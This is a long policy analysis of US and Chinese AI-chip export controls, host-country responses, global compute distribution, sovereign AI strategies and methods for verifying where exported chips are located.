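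Holland & Knight reports that the rule treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE) separately, requiring a licence for chips going there unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. Exporters already needed licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia under the October 2023 rules, so the exception is probably the more important change.

### Limits on foundries and chip designers

A restricted company can also obtain computing power by having a foreign foundry make a chip it designed, as happened when Sophgo passed chips made by TSMC to Huawei. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removes two ways of showing otherwise if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five newly controlled countries or in a country that the United States already restricts on security,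 missile or embargo grounds.

Foundries also now need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer is "approved" or "authorised". To qualify as authorised, a company must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of close American partners. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers without approval yet face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight. Because the rule depends on where a company is based, it could delay a designer that has no Chinese customers.

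### How host governments responded

Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). People and companies involved could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans. Import restrictions could do the most damage to Malaysia, whose economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by record exports driven by demand for AI-related products.

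Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of the US requirements, "We will comply". The trade ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington communicated them officially, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and imports of controlled chips. The Digital Ministry expects to present its data centre bill to parliament in 2027, so the February deadline for existing services may pass first.

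In a joint statement on 17 November, two Singaporean ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" for the country's companies and did not condone firms that used Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently announced new activities there, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. These American companies give Washington a reason to keep Singapore supplied with chips, but they do not need Singaporean firms to have equal access, because American buyers have an exemption.

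The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts a two-tier market, in which local operators have to apply for licences but Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. In Brazil, ABES, an association of about 2,000 software and technology companies, warned of similarly unequal competition with American subsidiaries, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026). The Brazilian government set up a task force to measure the impact. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the restrictions could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through its Redata programme.

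### Doubts about enforcement

The rule depends on data centres knowing who uses the chips they house, and some do not. Colocation operators provide the building, power and cooling, while their tenants bring the servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, told The Straits Times that these operators may know little about the ultimate users, and that confidentiality agreements bind most data centres. An operator may therefore be unable to answer a chip seller's questions even if it wants to cooperate, and the seller must then presume the worst.

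Ownership is also easy to obscure. In the Malaysian case that The Wall Street Journal described, the Chinese developer rented servers through a locally registered company. The new checks should catch a simple subsidiary, but a chain of holding companies or a nominal local owner is harder to detect. The rule also relies on BIS, which has only a few hundred staff, to judge the customers of data centres around the world.

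A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators and keep each one below the limit, provided the developer was not the main user at any site. Training a single large model across these sites would be difficult because the chips must exchange data constantly, but running finished models would work well because each site can answer different users' questions. The rule is therefore more likely to slow the training of large models than to stop Chinese companies from serving customers with American chips.

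Large cloud companies may turn Chinese customers away, because losing Nvidia's supply would cost them far more than the lost rent. Much of the rule's force comes from chip sellers, which can withhold the next delivery from a customer that will not answer questions. BIS has also shown it will punish individual firms. In November it blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Straits Times.

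### The Gulf agreements

A general rule applied to Southeast Asian hosts, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated their own terms. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. During President Trump's visit in May, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati company G42 and run with American companies. The UAE promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to prevent diversion.

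G42 had already made concessions over China, selling its stakes in Chinese firms and beginning to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion of investment in the United States in May 2025 and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. The kingdom's AI company, Humain, belongs to its sovereign wealth fund.

The first licences covered far fewer chips than had been announced. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

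| Buyer | Announced or reported in May 2025 | Licensed by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent |
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 chips a year | Microsoft: 60,400 A100-equivalents |
| Humain | 18,000 GB300s in a first phase | Up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent |

G42's licence covers about a third of the chips it was reportedly due to receive in a single year. Microsoft's figure of 60,400 A100-equivalents looks large because the A100, launched in 2020, is much slower than current chips. If Microsoft converted by total processing performance (TPP), the figure corresponds to about 5,600 B300s, the processors in Nvidia's GB300 systems.

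A licence sets a maximum and does not show how many chips have arrived. Microsoft said its own data centres in the UAE had accumulated 21,500 A100-equivalents by the end of the Biden administration. That equals roughly 6,800 H200s by total processing performance, a modest cluster compared with the announced campus. According to press reports in autumn 2025, American officials held back some licences while waiting for the UAE to finalise its promised investments in the United States.

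### The bargaining power of a host

A host country can offer land, electricity and sometimes money, or threaten to withhold them. American technology companies need large amounts of power, and new grid connections in the United States can take years, so a country that can supply a gigawatt quickly is valuable to them. However, many countries have land and power, while only a few firms can supply advanced AI chips. A company refused in one country can build in another, so hosts usually fail the replacement condition, which ASML's machines easily meet.

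Hosts would also lose more from a dispute. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment the country approved, according to The Straits Times. In CIMB's worst case, Malaysia would lose about 0.2 percentage points of growth if data centres were disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction under way were delayed. That loss would be bearable on its own, but the scenario excludes the threatened import restrictions, which could cost much more.

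The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a host country's bargaining position improves once a foreign investor has built something it cannot move, such as a mine or an oil well. He called this the obsolescing bargain. It applies in part to data centres, since Malaysia could tax or regulate an American operator that has already built there, and the US government cannot recall the chips. But AI chips lose much of their commercial value within a few years as faster ones appear. The operator then needs new chips, which require new US approval or at least another monthly report.

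Timing favours Washington even more when the company is not American. A Malaysian or Emirati operator must commit to buildings and power lines before it knows whether it will receive licences for the chips. BIS can approve chips in small batches and watch how the host country behaves.

Hosts could turn to Chinese chips instead. Supporters in Washington of the Gulf deals argued that refusing to sell would push buyers towards Huawei. The argument is weaker because Chinese foundries struggle to make enough advanced processors for Chinese customers. Malaysia's Johari has told operators that chips outside the American controls remain available, but these are less powerful.

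The UAE's special exception is the best evidence that a host country can win better terms. The UAE had more to offer than Malaysia, including capital that American AI companies wanted and a promise to build in the United States as well as at home. But the United States kept the right to decide which entities to approve, and the first licences covered only part of what the UAE had reportedly agreed. Malaysia had also made concessions, in its trade agreement and its chip permits, but still ended up on the list of five.

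## Unequal access to advanced chips among countries

The UAE negotiated its own terms for American chips, while Malaysia was put on a list of countries whose local companies need a licence for every shipment. These differences are examples of fragmentation of access, the division of countries into groups with different rights, prices or waiting times for advanced AI hardware. Some of the differences come from laws and others from the shortage of chips.

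Legal tiers are the most visible form of unequal access. A government sorts countries into groups and applies different export licence rules to each, as the United States does with Country Group D:5.

When home customers have priority, foreigners can still buy chips but must wait until suppliers have filled domestic orders. The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before suppliers could send them to China, but Nvidia persuaded Congress to drop it from the 2025 defence bill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now says that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, according to Eastland.

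Limited supply and high prices can exclude buyers even when no rule does. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production is limiting new AI computing capacity because factories take years to build, and rising costs could price out researchers, even in the United States. A university in a poorer country has the same legal right to buy chips as a large cloud company, but it cannot order years ahead or outbid that company.

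Rival technology stacks divide countries gradually. A stack is the combination of chips, software and cloud services that AI developers use. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and developers have to adapt that software for Huawei's Ascend processors. A country that builds its data centres around one stack has to pay to retrain engineers and rewrite software if it later switches.

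### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It was the most ambitious attempt to sort countries into legal tiers of chip access, but it never took full effect. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the framework gave 18 close allies preferential access, kept near-total restrictions on countries under an arms embargo and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. The framework also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

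The default cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by agreeing to align its controls with American ones, and small orders did not count towards the cap. G42's November 2025 licence allows up to 35,000 GB300s. If each counts as one B300 processor, that is 1.89 billion TPP, more than twice the default cap for the entire UAE.

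The four main producing countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were all among the 18, while Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE were in the middle group. Political trust explains the producers' access at least as well as their making indispensable parts does, since New Zealand and Ireland were also among the 18. But trust doesn't fully explain the list either, since Poland, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland were in the middle group.

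On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Trump administration put no general framework in its place. That same week it announced the AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

Governments in the middle group had reason to conclude that an alliance or EU membership did not guarantee equal access, and that a country with something to offer could do better by negotiating alone than by waiting for a general rule. The withdrawal gave them little lasting security because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, it left the underlying legal authority intact. In November 2026 BIS used that authority to impose a licence requirement on five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia.

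### American limits on sales to China

In January 2026, BIS moved exports of the H200 and similar chips to China to case-by-case review. The conditions place China in a legal tier and give American customers priority.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's volume cap limits total exports of a given chip to China and Macau to half the TPP of that chip that American customers have received since it first went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive 500,000 between them. Once American customers stop buying the H200 in favour of newer chips, the ceiling stops rising.

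The supply conditions require the seller to promise not to delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, and to certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and its newer Blackwell chips are made with closely related TSMC processes, so while TSMC's plants are nearly full, making new H200s for China would probably use capacity that could have made Blackwells. Selling finished chips already in stock would not raise this problem.

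None of these conditions protects buyers in third countries. A sale to China could delay a German or Brazilian company's order, and the seller could still truthfully certify that it had delayed no American order.

The rule also covers how the Chinese buyer uses the chips. The applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other places, and describe the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application.

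Chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added more than 40% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The approvals did not necessarily violate the BIS ban on military users, because the ban and the Pentagon's list use different definitions.

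#### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would shift part of this decision from the executive branch to Congress. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–2 in January 2026 would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then have blocked a sale by enacting a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A president who favoured the sale could have vetoed the resolution, so Congress would usually have needed a two-thirds majority in both houses.

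The version that negotiators cleared for the defence bill on 3 December is more direct and would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues, writing two days earlier, described the ban as permanent. The bill had not become law by 6 December. The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, so licensed H200 sales could presumably continue if Nvidia and its customers wanted them.

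The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. That would give the November rule on data centres a firmer legal basis.

### Chinese limits on American chips

The Chinese government has also limited purchases of foreign AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, and in November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, according to Reuters, Chinese customs officials told agents that Nvidia's H200 was not permitted.

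These measures make the licensing figures hard to interpret, because American conditions, Chinese discouragement and Nvidia's own caution could each explain why the approved chips had not shipped by May. Even if the United States repealed its controls, the old market would not return, because China wants guaranteed customers for Huawei and its other chip designers.

China has also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. The commerce ministry's draft of 16 October 2026 covers deploying restricted models overseas. It does not cover access through websites and apps, or technology that is already public. A data centre in Malaysia could keep running a Chinese model it had downloaded, but a Chinese company that installed a restricted model there might need a licence from Beijing.

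### Where the computing power is

Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records give a fairly good picture of where they go next. Epoch AI used these records in October 2026 to estimate each country's share (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself (Epoch AI). That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

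The American share has risen, according to the yearly figures from Epoch AI's data in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

| Period | United States | All other countries, including China |
|---|---|---|
| Each year from 2022 to 2024 | 60–63% | 37–40% |
| 2025 | about 72% | about 28% |
| First half of 2026 | 78% | 22% |

Countries outside the United States can gain more computing power each year even as their share of new supply falls. Worldwide additions of computing power have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the share outside the United States fell from about 38% to 28% between 2024 and 2025, those countries fell behind the United States but still received about 1.8 times as much new computing power in 2025 as in 2024 (2.5 × 28 ÷ 38).

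China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of their computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, the Chinese share rises to about 7.5%.

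These figures don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a company based in one country may build data centres in another, so some of the 18% located outside the two powers belongs to American firms. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals supplied about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, and a third of the computing power it could use to train the most advanced models. In April ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third, so the estimate depends heavily on the model used.

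Some rich countries have also fallen behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which traditionally had some of the world's leading supercomputers, now play only a marginal part in AI supercomputing. All three had legal permission to buy chips as part of the favoured group under the Diffusion Rule, but they lacked companies willing to spend on the scale of the American cloud firms.

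### What unequal access costs other countries

A country's share of computing power does not measure how much it loses by having less. CIMB's worst case for Malaysia includes only disruption to data centres, not the slower work of the companies that would have used them.

A B300 has 3.4 times the total processing performance of an H200 and draws 1,400 watts, compared with 700 for the H200. A country limited to H200s would therefore need 3.4 times as many chips and about 1.7 times as much electricity to reach the same peak performance, plus more buildings and cooling.

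Licensing delays also limit access. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If a country's purchases would otherwise have grown at that pace, a nine-month wait for licences would halve the amount it adds in any given quarter.

Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned with security. Banks, hospitals and governments increasingly need AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Attackers can use stolen accounts or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so export rules constrain them less than they constrain law-abiding defenders. Epoch AI found that one such model, GLM 5.3, could write working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders can download the same models, though they still need chips to run them.

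### How other countries have responded

Governments that want more control over their AI differ in how much of the supply chain they try to own. The programmes in the table come from Woodward and Rogoyski's mid-2026 survey.

| Country or bloc | Main effort | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion of AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024, and the Falcon open-weight models | American chips, under American conditions that limit cooperation with China |
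| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned for Humain, with a target of 2,200 megawatts | American technology and the rules attached to it |
| European Union | A €200 billion programme, including four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each | AI processors |
| India | Government-supported models for Indian languages and a supercomputer financed by the UAE | Capital and chips |
| Kenya | A data centre campus running on geothermal power | Hardware, platforms and partners |

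#### Building a national stack

Woodward and Rogoyski judge that no country other than the United States and China is on a credible path to an independent stack. Even those two lack complete stacks. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and the cost of training the leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A country that could afford such a cluster would still have to import the chips.

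Much of what governments call sovereign AI shifts their dependence on foreign suppliers from one part of the supply chain to another. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on an American cloud service may still need a licence from the US government for the processors. About 70% of the projects in the CNAS Sovereign AI Index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, so more than half of all the projects involve an American firm.

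Running a leading model is much cheaper than training one. Training can take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a few are enough to run the finished model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states own enough hardware to run models for their governments and essential services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the cluster prices above, $30,000 to $50,000 per processor, $100 million buys 2,000 to 3,300 processors. That would be too few to train a rival to the best models, but enough to keep a tax office or a hospital network running if a foreign supplier cut off service.

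#### Specialising in a part others need

A country can also specialize in a step of the supply chain that others cannot easily replace. The producing countries already do this, and it brings them income, skilled work and a reason for Washington to consult them. But the strategy has given the Dutch government much less influence over American policy than ASML's monopoly might suggest. Few countries can copy it, because ASML and the Japanese resist makers built their positions over decades, mostly before anyone thought of them as assets in AI policy.

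#### Pooling with others

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Countries that cannot afford a large cluster alone can share one, and the EU's gigafactories are the largest attempt to do this by countries other than the United States and China. Five gigafactories would together hold about 500,000 processors, fewer than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single data centre owned by SpaceX. European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity, which raises the cost of training.

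One large shared site can train models that five small national ones could not, and a bloc placing a single order may get better terms from Nvidia. However, the members have to agree on where to build the site and who may use it first. Coalitions that include the United States, such as Pax Silica, its group of partner countries in the chip supply chain, raise different questions because the strongest member also writes the export rules.

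#### Buying from both sides

Buying both American and Chinese chips would protect a country against a cut-off by either power, but few Chinese chips are available. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei loses access to foreign memory. Chinese customers want most of that output.

In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules, because the chips were probably made with American technology.

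Countries can hedge more easily with software than with hardware. Many use Chinese open-weight models as insurance against losing access to American ones. In a British and American government test in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. It was still useful for ordinary work. This insurance has limits, because Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing the next generation. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough chips to run them.

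### Does concentrated supply make AI easier to govern?

Some researchers see an advantage in the concentration that worries other governments. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still halt or slow AI development if they came to believe it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. The paper's plan would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all but small chip clusters into internationally monitored data centres. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to make sure they went only to those sites.

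The plan depends on the supply chain staying concentrated enough for inspectors to monitor. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, and thinks the proliferation of chips may be impossible to reverse. On this view, a government that spreads chips widely today may permanently give up the option of carrying out the plan.

Algorithmic progress limits how long the option lasts. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100s to train. At the slow rate, 758 H100s, about the number that triggers the American rule on data centres, could train it in the same time after about four and a half years (100,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 132 ≈ 3^4.44). At the fast rate, they could do so after a little over one year. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research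 that makes training more efficient, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

#### Fairness

Excluded countries can reasonably ask why they should bear the burden of a system in which they have no vote. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. That is roughly 75 times as much per person as countries other than the United States and China have received. People in those countries can use American services online, but on terms that American companies and officials set.

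Monitoring does not require this inequality. Barnett's plan needs chips to be in known places under inspection, and a data centre in Malaysia could meet that condition as well as one in Texas. It also needs the United States to accept inspectors, since no rival would stop training on trust alone. Current American policy concentrates chips at home without limiting how much computing power companies there may use to train a model. Because the policy mainly determines who has the chips, it is a poor substitute for the kind of agreement Barnett wants.

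#### Dependence

A government that controls the supply can also use that control for other ends. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Allies had no exemption at first, and President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

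The June order applied to models, not chips. A government cannot switch off processors that a foreign company already owns as easily as it can cut off access to a model, so owning chips gives more protection than a subscription, at least until the chips need replacing. American companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to resist cut-offs, though this did not stop the June order.

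#### Incentives to build substitutes

Heavy use of export controls may also destroy the concentration of chip supply that makes them work. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia restored its older system, GLONASS, and China and Europe built BeiDou and Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington because no promise of access could be entirely credible.

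If chips followed the same course as satellites, inspectors would have more factories to watch, including some in countries that refused to cooperate. The comparison is imperfect because a state can buy or build satellites in about a decade, whereas China, which has far more money and motive than any third country, still cannot make an EUV machine for factory use. This and Huawei's small output suggest that the controls are unlikely in the next few years to create a rival supply chain large enough to defeat monitoring.

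In the longer term, export controls risk strengthening alternative suppliers. Chinese toolmakers have already gained market share under the controls, and each round of restrictions gives other buyers another reason to pay for alternatives. A government that wanted to preserve the option of restraint could offer other countries reliable access to chips in return for inspections. This would weaken their reasons to build substitutes and keep the chips where inspectors could find them.

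## Security standards as a condition of access

Selling chips to other countries in return for inspections rests on the assumptions that suppliers withhold chips because they fear theft, diversion and misuse, that a buyer can prove it prevents all three, and that suppliers can then sell it more chips without adding to the danger. If these assumptions hold, a Malaysian company could get the hardware it wants and Washington could still keep that hardware away from China.

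### Testing the premises

Suppliers have reason for these fears. The Gigabyte rack that turned up in Shanghai shows that diversion happens, and Chinese developers openly rent chips abroad. The main theft risk is to model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the result of an expensive training run without needing the chips to train the model. Washington has been less consistent about theft. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule on data centres removed the export control that the AI Diffusion Rule had placed on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

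But suppliers also withhold chips for reasons that better security cannot remove. TSMC's plants are nearly full, and American officials want domestic customers served first. These officials also reportedly held back licences for the UAE while waiting for it to finalise investments.

A buyer can much more easily prove where a chip is than what it is computing.

Recent American policy gives only limited support to the idea that proof of security widens access. The UAE is the best example in its favour. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule that removed the country from two groups with limited access to licence exceptions, but reserved AI chips for approved entities. In Malaysia, by contrast, exemption from the new country licence depends on American ownership, so a Malaysian company cannot qualify by improving its security. Ownership is a rough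 substitute for security, since American authorities can punish an American parent company more easily.

### The scheme of approved data centres

The United States once offered this bargain formally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) made foreign data centres eligible for the kind of standing approval that Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China then held. An approved operator could receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

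Applicants had to disclose their customers and any links to entities on American security lists, according to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?*. They also needed a cybersecurity plan that met the standards of NIST, the US standards agency, including rules on who could log in and how staff would report incidents. Approved sites had to maintain strict access controls and round-the-clock monitoring, report regularly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and admit inspectors. BIS guidance added that the host government might also have to give assurances.

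In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule split the scheme into two types of approval, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Companies from the United States and some allied countries could apply for a "universal" approval to build almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and close partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. A company with 200,000 chips could install at most 14,000 in Malaysia. Companies from most other countries could apply for a "national" approval, which limited them to named locations and a set scale. Even operators that met the security standard faced a quota, so BIS accepted the third premise only in part.

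The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but the rule's text stayed in force. After a decision by the congressional audit office GAO, the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies still had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. The November 2026 rule ended that uncertainty by formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule, and it also removed the data centre scheme. The scheme was older than the Diffusion Rule, so BIS could have restored the 2024 version. BIS gave no separate reason for dropping the scheme in its summary of the new rule. Foreign operators now have no general way to earn standing approval, and must rely on individual licences or on a special arrangement like the UAE's.

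### Inspections and customer checks

Governments and companies could still use many of these checks as licence conditions. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten that they think BIS, exporters or auditors could put in place within about a year. The table gives their ratings for eight. "Novel" means nobody yet uses the check to enforce export controls.

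| Check | Question | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Where is the chip? | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Where is the chip? | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Where is the chip? | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Random requests to return a chip | Where is the chip? | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
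| Reply time to a trusted server | Where is the chip? | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Who is the buyer? | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | What is it for? | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power sold to customers | What is it for? | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Only location checks get the highest rating for effectiveness. Misuse is harder to rule out, because the same chips can train a weapons model or a translation model. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. However, those tests involved cooperative data centres, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise its work.

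Physical inspections can also fail. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and look for signs of label tampering. For greater certainty, an inspector could verify a running chip's identity cryptographically.

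Random return requests would spare inspectors the trip. BIS would pick serial numbers and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a share m of an owner's chips has gone missing, the chance that n requests include at least one missing chip is approximately

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m)^n

The press and Nvidia counts of Megaspeed's processors differed by about 37%. If that share of a company's chips were missing, ten requests would give BIS a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1% were missing, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance.

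All these checks need a reliable list of the chips that should be at each site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem in Iraq, where its inspections of particular facilities missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. It now weighs a wide range of information about each country as a whole. Chip inspectors could similarly compare customs data, sales records and electricity use with what they find.

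### Locating a chip by its reply time

Recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity. To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

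A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, and it has to go there and back, so

Maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. The table uses approximate straight-line distances from a hypothetical server in Singapore.

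| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply by fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 milliseconds |
| Phnom Penh | 1,140 km | 11.4 milliseconds |
| Sanya, on the southern tip of Hainan | 1,980 km | 19.8 milliseconds |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 milliseconds |

No chip in southern China could reply within 5 milliseconds. But real replies take longer than the minimum, because cables do not run straight and routers add delay, so a chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur might also exceed that limit. A 10-millisecond limit would allow more delay and still exclude both China and Cambodia, another D:5 country. With a 15-millisecond limit, a chip in Phnom Penh could pass.

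A smuggler could shorten the delay with a private radio link, since radio waves travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that replied in 10 milliseconds could then be up to 1,500 kilometres away, which still rules out Sanya but no longer rules out Phnom Penh.

With several servers, a verifier can narrow a chip's location to the area where the servers' circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method and warns that network measurements are not enough on their own. Precision depends on having a server nearby. In tests on rented cloud chips, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located one type of chip to within 79 kilometres where servers were dense, and another to within 298 kilometres where the closest one was farther away.

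### What reply times cannot show

An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than the physical limit, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server that contacted it. A slow reply shows almost nothing about location, because a chip in Singapore on a bad connection can reply as slowly as one in Shenzhen. A regulator would therefore have to make owners responsible for producing fast replies and investigate chips that never do.

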